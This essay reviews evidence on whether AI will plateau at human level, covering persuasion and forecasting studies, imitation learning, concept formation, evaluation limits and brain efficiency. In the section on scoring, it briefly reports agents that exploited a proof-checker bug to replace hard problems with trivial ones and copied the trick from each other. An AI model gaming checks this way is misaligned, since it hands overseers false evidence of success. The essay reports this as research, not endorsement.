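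They also hold that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who work with AI. The LessWrong reply objects that this is true by definition, since every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* likewise rejects the idea that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. A fairer test is whether the person still adds anything. Kasparov promoted human-computer chess teams for about two decades after his defeat, but according to the LessWrong reply, the human had stopped contributing by around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a person can now hardly do better than defer to the machine.

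### Persuasion against paid experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of persuasion so far. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

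The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The table gives the average change in opinion compared with the control group, in percentage points.

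| Persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, so that row does not add up to the same total as the others.)

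On this evidence, AI's lead is large. Elite debaters beat random online workers by 3.6 points, and AI beat the debaters by another 4.6. None of the 318 estimates for individual human performances exceeded the AI average.

Speed explains most of the AI's lead over coached debaters. The AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and pace, its lead fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate.

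This result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning that the human weakness was speed, since at equal speed the AI was no better than a well-prepared debater. But they had also assumed that speed rarely matters outside games, and here it decided the outcome of a task they had chosen themselves.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted such tests in their essay, because people often give to charity voluntarily. Their prediction concerns actions against a person's own interest, which no experiment can ethically test when the stakes are high. The LessWrong reply cites suicides linked to chatbots,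 but individual cases cannot show whether AI is more persuasive than a human would have been.

The effects also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations in the first three experiments. AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left AI 1.5 points ahead. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

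Researchers from universities and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran the study, so the evidence does not come from an AI company. They registered their plans in advance and published the data needed to recompute the results, but not most of the transcripts. The experiments covered only text conversations between strangers, most of them paid survey participants. A trusted friend or an in-person salesperson might be more persuasive than a debater typing. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* predicts that AI will become far superhuman at most things but expresses doubt that it is already superhuman at persuasion.

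### Forecasting tournaments

AI's results in forecasting are closer to a tie. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the answers can't have leaked into a model's training data. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute says the overall results fit parity better than an AI lead.

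AI reached that point quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.117 in October 2024, and Grok 4.20 had 0.102 a year later. Superforecasters were then 0.017 points ahead, and the institute extrapolated parity for November 2026. The July result came four months earlier than that, so progress showed no sign of slowing as AI neared expert level. By October 2025, the median member of the public had also fallen from second place to 22nd as AI systems overtook them. AI therefore seems to have gone from ordinary to expert forecasting in about two years at most, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected than the decades it took in chess.

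Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity claim in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in July 2024, when participants worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, and earlier trials found that teams do better. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute admits that its statistical link to the 2024 forecasts gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

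A second objection is that AI may be copying market prices. Forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. *The copier line* notes that a model that reads the price and adjusts it would be expected to produce a correlation this high. Matching a market this way takes little forecasting ability and offers no way to beat the market.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, teams of professional forecasters beat teams of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the gap was 11 points in the first quarter and 20 in the last. In May 2026 the professionals were still ahead of individual bots. A straight-line projection showed simple bots, without elaborate software around them, catching up around June 2027.

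On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Among hundreds of entrants, other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies calls such wins "exhibition results" because they are less strict than a head-to-head match. That description is fair, since entrants in an open cup answer different numbers of questions and the best professional teams don't have to take part.

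Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far. A tie with individual experts does not show that AI meaningfully outperforms teams, and many ForecastBench questions concern share prices or economic statistics rather than geopolitics. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would get about as good as trained people, so only a clear lead would prove them wrong, not the closing gap that the LessWrong reply counts as evidence against them.

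### How much better forecasts could get

In July, Scott Alexander announced the arrival of AI superforecasters in his Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He has since put the chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters at about 70%. Daniel Reeves, his main opponent on how accurate forecasts can get, co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for American football games and 6% for film revenues. If skilled forecasters improve so little on a crude model, perhaps most of the remaining error is due to chance.

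Alexander replies that sports leagues try to make results unpredictable, with salary caps and evenly matched teams. In the football data, the markets beat a flat guess of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while professionals forecasting world events on Metaculus beat it by 0.13. World events must therefore be more predictable than football games, but these scores do not measure how much better than the professionals a forecaster could do.

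To estimate the ceiling, he uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, the best AI about 30, professionals about 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then supposes that AI could improve on the best people by as much as earlier advances improved on their predecessors.

| Comparison | AI's ceiling | Probability given to an event that will happen |
|---|---|---|
| From simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
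| From professionals to the best human team | 65 | 56% |
| From top humans to chess engines | 85 | 62% |

The last column assumes that a market of skilled humans gives the event a 50% chance. Alexander admits that these are rough analogies with partly guessed inputs, and the answer depends largely on which analogy is chosen. The analogies still show that a large lead in rank could be a small lead in practice. A forecaster who says 54% where the best humans say 50% would win tournaments but seldom change anyone's decision.

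Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that experts still consider it worse than top superforecasters on conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Policymakers mostly need answers to conditional questions, which are also harder to grade because only one of the two conditions occurs.

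### Mathematics and protein structure

Chance does not limit performance in mathematics, because a proof is either valid or not. A perfect score in a contest is weak evidence of how far AI's ability can go, because the examiners already knew the answers and the paper had a maximum score. Unsolved research problems are a better test, because an AI that solves one has done something no person had managed, and mathematicians can always pose a harder one.

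The LessWrong reply cites OpenAI's 2026 announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Telling the Future cites language models' success with important open problems as a reason for dropping an earlier doubt that they could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge.

Solving one problem does not show that AI is ahead of mathematicians. That would require knowing how many problems the AI had tried and failed to solve, and how hard people had worked on the ones it did solve. A company's announcement is also weaker evidence than a proof that outside experts or proof-checking software have verified. Mathematics has the advantage that anyone with the necessary background can check a published proof without trusting the company or repeating its training run.

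The same reply gives predicting protein structure as another task that does not depend on speed. Accuracy had stalled at about 40% before DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to about 90%. A forecaster who had assumed the remaining error was irreducible would have been badly wrong. However, the 40% came from earlier software designed by people, not from people predicting shapes unaided, so the example shows AlphaFold overtaking older software more than AI overtaking human thought.

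### A sample of tasks that are easy to score

These tasks are mostly ones on which AI was likely to do well, so they are not a fair sample of human work. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner within hours, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Researchers can tell when AI passes people only on tasks where they can score both, and developers can train AI most effectively on those same tasks.

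Persuasion and forecasting are partial exceptions, since their feedback is slower and noisier. AI has little or no lead in forecasting, as one would expect if poor feedback holds it back, but it has a large lead in persuasion. Even these tests cover only the parts of each task that fit into a scored trial. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions after a conversation of about 15 minutes, whereas a negotiator may need months to win someone's trust. Forecasting tournament questions have to resolve within a season, so they can't show who is better at predicting the world in twenty years.

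## Whether learning from humans caps AI at human level

One argument that AI can't go far beyond people rests partly on developers' reliance on tasks that are easy to score. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and developers then adjust it using people's grades or tests that people designed. If every good idea in the text came from a person, and graders reward only what they recognise as good, it is hard to see how the model could become better than those writers and graders.

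The argument combines a claim about imitation, a claim about concepts and a claim about evaluation. Each could limit different tasks.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting internet text can require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. His example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The writer could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633, but a model reads 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. If the primes have several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

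Ordinary text has the same asymmetry. A scientific paper may report a measurement that took two years to make, and a model that could predict the result would have knowledge that the researchers got only by measuring it.

The example shows that the training task has no ceiling at human level, but it doesn't show that a model will get far above that level. A model fails when the primes are very large. Language models already predict text better than people do, but when they first did so, they were still much worse than people at most intellectual work.

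Some people defend the cap by saying that a language model is only a next-token predictor. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* objects that this describes the model's training task rather than the trained model. In the same sense, a human brain is a predictor of its next sensory input. If training by prediction were enough to cap a system, it would be hard to explain how people came up with anything new.

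### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the imitation argument directly. Starting from about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023, they trained small language models to predict the next character in the written record of a game. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

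The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model was 450 to 500 points above the best players in its training data, enough to score more than 90% against them. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The explanation is that the model takes a kind of majority vote. A perfect imitator of k players gives each move y in position x the average of the probabilities with which the players would choose it:

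p(y|x) = (1/k)·(f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x))

If the model picks moves with exactly these probabilities, its expected result is the average of the players' results, which can't exceed that of the best player. But developers can also set a temperature, τ, that changes the probabilities to

p(y|x)^(1/τ), divided by the sum of the same expression over all moves

A temperature below 1 makes likely moves even more likely. Suppose players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose equally among six blunders.

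| Temperature | Best move | Each blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.4% |

At the lowest temperature in the table, the model almost always plays the best move, although no individual player does. Lowering the temperature fails if players tend to make the same mistake. If 60% of players chose the same blunder and 40% chose the best move, a model at a temperature of 0.25 would play the blunder 84% of the time.

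Zhang and colleagues think their third model did not improve on the players it learned from because their play lacked variety. A player rated 1000 often plays like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, and averaging many players' moves removes those slips. Averaging does not raise 1500-rated play to 2000 in the same way, because players at that level share the errors that remain. The choices of players in the 1500 group did vary less, which fits this explanation, but the researchers could measure variety only in positions that occurred often, which excludes most of the middle of a game.

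They also prove that a model can surpass its teachers by combining specialists. If each expert is reliable in one area and guesses at random elsewhere, the right answer is the most common one in every area. A model at low temperature favors the most common answer, so it can be good at all of them. A language model trained on text by doctors, lawyers and engineers is in a similar position.

The experiment therefore refutes the claim that an imitator can never beat the people it imitates, but it does not show how far beyond them imitation can go. A player rated 1500 is an ordinary club player, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions human experts could not.

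### Concepts that nobody has written down

To go further, AI might need ideas that are missing from its training data. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier and credit it to Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of their Google DeepMind report. The hypothesis is that a system trained mainly on human writing can recombine the concepts it finds there but can't form new basic ones. Before anyone could write about force, somebody had to pick it out from experience and name it. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't do this, because only an agent with experiences can connect the physical world to symbols. If he is right, superhuman results from today's models come only from speed and memory.

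To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

That seems right, but nobody alive before Newton could have done it either. More than two centuries passed between Newton's laws and general relativity, and in that time many people built instruments, ran experiments and developed new mathematics. The thought experiment shows that old texts are not enough to reach modern physics, but not that a machine with the same texts, instruments and time would do worse than people did.

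*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes Lerchner's wider argument, the "abstraction fallacy," as a claim about consciousness, which he thinks depends on particular physical processes rather than on running the right program. A system could lack consciousness and still find useful concepts, so the argument establishes a barrier to finding them only if doing so requires experience.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, defends a similar premise using the history of general relativity. He distinguishes abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising, from deduction, which derives consequences from known rules, and induction, which finds rules in repeated observations. He accepts that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions, but argues that a language model could not have come up with those assumptions.

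Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, says induction would not have helped Einstein develop general relativity, because the data gave almost no reason to replace Newton's theory. Experiments had confirmed that inertial and gravitational mass are equal to within about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, seemed to point to an undiscovered planet. A system trained only to reduce its prediction error would have had very little error left to reduce. Einstein started from imagined physical situations in which acceleration feels like gravity. Zahavy thinks AI would need something comparable, such as a simulated physical world in which it can act.

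Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, reply that Max Planck needed no bodily experience in 1900 when he proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed units. He was trying to solve a problem in the mathematics of heat radiation. They also cite an objection that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction from quantum theory. Feynman knew which equations he was looking for, so his derivation shows that another route exists, but not that anyone would have found it first.

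They argue instead that models are limited because being wrong has no consequences for them. In their view, people abandon a theory when the consequences of keeping it become too serious, but a language model faces none because its parameters stay fixed while it answers. That may be true of a model in use, but not of one in training. In RL, a wrong answer changes the parameters, which is roughly the kind of consequence they ask for.

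### Models trained on old text

An experiment would be better evidence than historical examples. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Researchers can't test this by telling a current model to forget what came later, because such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

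*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) shows how persistent that knowledge is. The researchers asked three leading models to work out the physics of a world that follows Aristotle's principles. GPT passed four of five trials, Claude two and Gemini none. All 15 answers had the required structure, but the failed ones reintroduced Newtonian ideas. Models evidently have trouble setting aside concepts they have learned, although setting aside a known theory is a different skill from inventing an unknown one.

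Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called TypewriterLM and compares it with others on easy school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% |
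| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% |

None of the historical models is good enough to test Hassabis's question fairly. A model that struggles with school science would fail to find general relativity whether or not an abstraction barrier exists. The models are weak partly because little old text survives in usable form. TypewriterLM's collection of text from 1700 to 1913 contains 54 billion tokens, about 4% of what Chinchilla was trained on. Much less text survives from before Newton, so nobody can run the original thought experiment as described.

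The largest of these models, talkie, gives a small hint of what they can do with unfamiliar ideas. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) gave models trained on text from before 1931 a few examples of programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models did far worse than models trained on the web, but improved slowly with scale. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this to suggest that talkie understood inverse functions, though making this change is still far from inventing a concept.

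A success would also be hard to trust. Text from after talkie's cutoff slipped into its training data, so it has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. The developer of GPT-1900 tried something closer to Hassabis's test, using RL to train the model to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect (*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*). But *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard version of the underlying model was trained on some text from after 1900. Whoever chose the observations also knew that they would lead to new physics, whereas physicists in 1900 had to work out which of their many puzzles mattered.

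### Many copies of a human-level system

Genewein and colleagues reply that even if the barrier exists, it would limit each AI system but not necessarily a large group of them. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, developers could run 100,000 times as many copies in five years as they can today, or fewer copies at higher speed. A group of that size could outperform any human organisation even if no member were cleverer than a human expert.

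This reply works best for tasks that people can divide up using existing concepts, such as checking every contract in a large company or porting old software to a new language. It works less well for the discoveries that motivated the argument. If no copy can form a new basic concept, a million copies can't either, unless something about the group makes up for what each member lacks. Human organisations gain from having members who know different things. Genewein and colleagues say that today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation. They leave open whether copies of one model can do better.

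A group that proposed new concepts would still have to test them. Faster computers don't speed up chemical reactions, and nobody can simulate a new organism accurately enough to skip the laboratory. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect progress on such questions to depend on the speed of experiments rather than the growth of computing. AI would then improve more slowly, but it would not have to stop at human level.

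### When nobody can score the work

Training by trial and error requires a score for each attempt. Genewein and colleagues use the term Evaluation Problem for the difficulty of producing such scores quickly and reliably once AI outperforms the people who judge it. Without quick, reliable scores, improvement could stall, or a system could learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

In a few fields, a computer can score work at any level of ability. The rules of chess determine who won, however strong the players are. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal proof, so it can accept a proof that no mathematician would have found. A computer can also time a program, which gives a useful score even when the program is faster than any that people have written. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs, used such scores to find faster ways to multiply matrices.

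Automatic checks cover less than they seem to. Tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, so a program can pass them all and still have a security hole. A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is interesting, or whether its formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In a case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the checking software that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but the problem wasn't visible in the scores.

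Developers rely on people's judgement, or on AI trained to imitate it, to assess essays, business strategy and choices of research topic. This doesn't limit AI to what the judges could produce themselves, because good work is often easier to recognise than to create. Many readers can tell which of two novels is better without being able to write either.

Combining judges also helps, for the same reason that averaging chess players does. If each judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of 101 judges picks it about 98% of the time. At 50%, extra judges add nothing, and below 50% they make the result worse. Judges could fall below 50% if an answer is wrong in a way that most people find convincing, which is a real risk given how well AI already persuades people.

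Expert judgement is also slow. A single test of Khatri and colleagues' maths model required marking 16,000 answers. A computer did this automatically, but an expert who spent an hour on each would need about eight years of full-time work.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The best evidence that AI can improve without human examples or human judges comes from two Google DeepMind programs from 2017. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules of Go and began by playing at random, whereas the original AlphaGo had begun by imitating games between strong human players.

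The program used a neural network that assigned a probability to each possible move in a position and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search procedure used the network to explore many possible continuations. The search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. After each game, DeepMind's software trained the network to match the moves the search had selected and to predict the winner. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. Because the program was playing itself, it always had an opponent of its own strength.

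DeepMind reported that after three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind used a larger network and trained it for 40 days to overtake the version that had beaten Ke Jie. It also trained a network of the same design on human games instead of self-play. That network predicted professionals' moves better but played Go worse, so in this case learning from people held the program back.

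AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In chess it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest engines, after about four hours of training. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games, a job that would have taken a single chip more than two years.

For board games, these programs refute both the imitation argument and the evaluation argument. They are weaker evidence about whether AI can form its own concepts. AlphaGo Zero discovered on its own standard sequences of moves that people had developed over centuries, and it came to prefer some new ones. But a defender of the abstraction barrier can answer that the rules already defined the stones, points and turns, while a scientist has to find out which objects and categories to use.

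The method carries over to other work only to the extent that the work resembles a game. Go has an exact simulator, so mistakes do no harm and a game takes minutes. It also has an indisputable score and an opponent that improves at the right pace. Formal mathematics has such a score but no natural opponent, so someone or something must keep supplying problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one AI system could set problems for another to solve. In programming the score is only partly reliable, and nobody has an adequate simulator for medicine or politics.

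When developers train a language model on the best answers of an earlier one, they use part of AlphaGo Zero's method, in which the network learned from its own search. Selecting those answers is essential. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unselected output stop improving and can get worse.

### How long each limit could last

Imitation limits only those AI systems that learn solely from human examples, and it limits them most where people make the same errors. Leading developers have long used reinforcement learning too, and since 2024 they have used it on a large scale for tasks that a computer can score. Imitation is therefore no longer a reason to expect AI to level off at human level on tasks that can be scored automatically and reliably.

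An abstraction barrier would matter most in basic science and least in accounting, law or routine programming, where the concepts already exist. It could last as long as developers train AI mainly on text. Zahavy expects that AI would need to learn from the physical world, or a good simulation of it, to get past the barrier, and so do Genewein and colleagues. Nobody knows how long that would take to develop, and no experiment has yet shown that the barrier exists.

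The lack of good scores will hold AI back longer where results arrive slowly and few trials can run at once. A system that recommends products can learn from thousands of customers in a day. One that designs drugs may not get clinical trial results for years, but it can have many candidates in testing at the same time. A government can't test thousands of economic policies in parallel, and the effects of one may take a decade to appear. In areas like economic policy, AI could stay close to the best human judgement for decades, even while it moves far ahead in mathematics and programming.

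## Whether the human brain or physics sets a ceiling

Imitation, missing concepts and poor scoring are limits that come from how developers train AI. AI could also level off near human level for a more fundamental reason, if the human brain were close to the best that any physical system can do.

The brain proves that matter can support human intelligence, so whatever ceiling physics sets is at least that high. Its existence doesn't rule out greater intelligence. Similarly, birds showed engineers that flight was possible, but the speed of the fastest bird didn't indicate how fast a jet could fly.

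### What limits a brain

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the energy the body uses at rest. Our ancestors had to find that energy as food and get rid of the heat. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Each person starts learning almost from nothing and stops at death. Someone who takes in five words a second for 64 years gets through about 10 billion words, a tenth of what OpenAI trained GPT-3 on.

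Evolution selected brains for survival and reproduction, not science, and has had little time to improve the human design. Jacob Cannell, a LessWrong writer on brain efficiency, describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain whose main novelty is language. If he is right, evolution had barely begun to produce minds capable of science when people started building computers.

Bostrom compared brains with machines in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The table gives figures from the book, as extracted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

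| | Brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one element | 200 cycles a second | 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of signals | up to 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second |
| Largest volume with a 10-millisecond round trip | 0.11 m³ | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ m³ |
| Number of elements | just under 100 billion neurons | no fixed limit |
| Items in working memory | 4 or 5 | depends on the hardware |

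The third row gives the size of the largest system in which any two parts can exchange signals within a hundredth of a second. A machine could be a ball about 1,000 kilometres across, while a brain could occupy 110 litres. The human brain occupies little more than one litre, so food, heat and birth limit its size long before slow nerves do.

A larger brain is not necessarily more intelligent. Sperm whales have brains five times the size of ours. Long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, the part most involved in reasoning, compared with about 20 billion in humans. Removing the limit on size would help AI only if developers also knew how to organise and train the larger system.

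### Why a ceiling at human level would need a cause

Skull size and lifespan limit human brains but not data centres, so these limits give no reason to expect AI to level off near human level. If it did, there would have to be another explanation. Suppose the ceiling of an AI method is equally likely to fall in any of ten orders of magnitude, and "near human level" covers one of them. The chance that the ceiling falls near human level is then 10%.

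In the same illustration, if five of the ten orders of magnitude lie below human level, the method has a 50% chance of never reaching it. The absence of a special barrier at human level is therefore not evidence that current methods will get past it.

AI could still level off near human ability for a reason, such as being trained on human work. Problems may also become much harder just beyond what people can solve, so that the first general AI gets stuck about where we do. But engineers can already describe many technologies that look feasible and mainly lack enough skilled people to work out the details. If they are feasible, a mind only somewhat better than ours, or many minds as good as ours, could help develop them.

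AI's first plateau could also be higher than the human one, because developers optimise AI for intellectual tasks, whereas evolution rewarded intelligence only as far as it helped animals reproduce. Once a species dominates its surroundings, the reward for extra intelligence may shrink. This argument assumes that developers can search for good designs at least as well as evolution did, which is unproven for general intelligence.

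### Cannell's case that brains are near the limit

It would be less surprising for AI to level off near human ability if evolution had already brought the brain close to the physical optimum. Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is close to the optimum for a conventional computer of its size and power.

Cannell starts with about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, each active on average once every two seconds, which gives 10¹⁴ operations a second. He treats each operation as a multiplication with about 8 bits of precision, done with a varying signal rather than digital logic. For the signal to stand out from thermal noise, each multiplication needs about 100,000 charged particles with around 0.1 electronvolts (1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules) each. All the synapses together then need at least 0.16 watts, and sending signals along the brain's wiring takes up to about 1 watt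 more. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts, which would be within about a factor of ten of the minimum.

He explains the slowness of neurons in the same way. A copy of the brain's circuits that ran a thousand times faster would need a thousand times the power, or 10 kilowatts in a volume of about a litre. At a million times the speed, it would need 10 megawatts and would be hotter than the surface of the sun. He thinks a slow machine with a huge memory is the best use of a small energy budget.

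Physicists have doubted that the brain is so close to the limit. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, interviewed several of them for a study of the computing power needed to match the brain. David Wolpert expected signalling along nerve fibres to be very far from the theoretical limits of efficiency (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020).

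The essay *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's calculation step by step. Cannell assumes that a reliable bit takes about 50 times the energy of Landauer's limit, but the laws of physics allow a computer to recover most of that energy. Multiplication also doesn't have to use noisy analogue signals. The minimum energy for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using any.

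Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of every operation as heat, and agreed that he should state this more carefully. With that qualification, the two sides disagree more about engineering than physics. Computers that recover their energy may never become practical, but the difficulty of building superconducting wires is much weaker evidence for a ceiling than a law of thermodynamics would be.

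Other critics question whether Cannell measured the right thing. In the LessWrong discussion *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one critic points out that the energy needed to imitate a synapse is different from the energy needed for the thinking that synapses make possible. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers with far less energy than a person does, because it doesn't imitate a person. Cannell concedes that brains are inefficient at recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

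Chips and brains can also be compared by energy efficiency. At 10¹⁴ operations a second and 10 watts, the brain performs 10¹³ operations per joule. Nvidia's Rubin reaches 2.5 × 10¹³ at its peak, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the best possible conventional chip is 4.7 × 10¹⁵, or 470 times as many as the brain. If each synaptic event is worth ten operations, which Cannell allows, the ratio falls to 47. These comparisons are rough because the operations differ in precision, but they suggest that even conventional chips could become more efficient than brains at arithmetic.

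Brains need to move far less data than computer chips do, because each synapse both stores and uses its own setting. Cannell calculates that a graphics chip would need about a kilowatt, 100 times the power of the whole brain, just to read 10¹⁴ eight-bit values a second from its memory.

### Why an efficiency limit is not a limit on ability

Even if Cannell were right about every number, AI could still outperform people, because it doesn't have to run on 10 watts. A commenter in the prize discussion imagines an AI that is as capable as a person but uses 1,000 times as much power as a brain. It would use 20 kilowatts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $2 an hour, less than most workers earn. A one-gigawatt data centre could run 50,000 such systems.

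Cannell largely agrees. He answers that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of power, enough for about 250 million such systems, and that energy matters more for robots, which have to carry their supply. He is arguing against the prediction that an AI could improve itself a millionfold within days on the same chips. He expects smooth but transformative progress, with a singularity around 2048, and thinks the world could eventually run as many as a trillion AI systems, each with the computing power of a brain. His argument is therefore a reason to expect AI capabilities to rise more slowly, not to stop at human level.

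### Deutsch on universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, argues more directly that AI can't be fundamentally more intelligent than people. He considers people universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. An artificial general intelligence would be a universal explainer too, so it could understand the same range of things.

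In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asks Deutsch to justify this. Deutsch starts from a result in the theory of computation that any universal computer can run any program another can run, given enough time and memory. He takes brains to be universal in this sense, so hardware can give one mind an advantage over another only in speed and memory, and people can add both by using computers. If some concept needed a special kind of brain tissue, he argues, an artificial device could compute the same signals in its place.

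In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch compares belief in truths that only superhumans can understand to belief in the supernatural. Participants in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion that quotes the passage, answer that a difference in quantity can become a difference in kind. A young child can learn to carry out every step of a calculation in logic without knowing what it is for. An adult with an endless notebook could carry out the steps of a superhuman argument in the same way, but whatever understanding resulted would belong to the person and notebook together, and the person could not use it to think of anything new.

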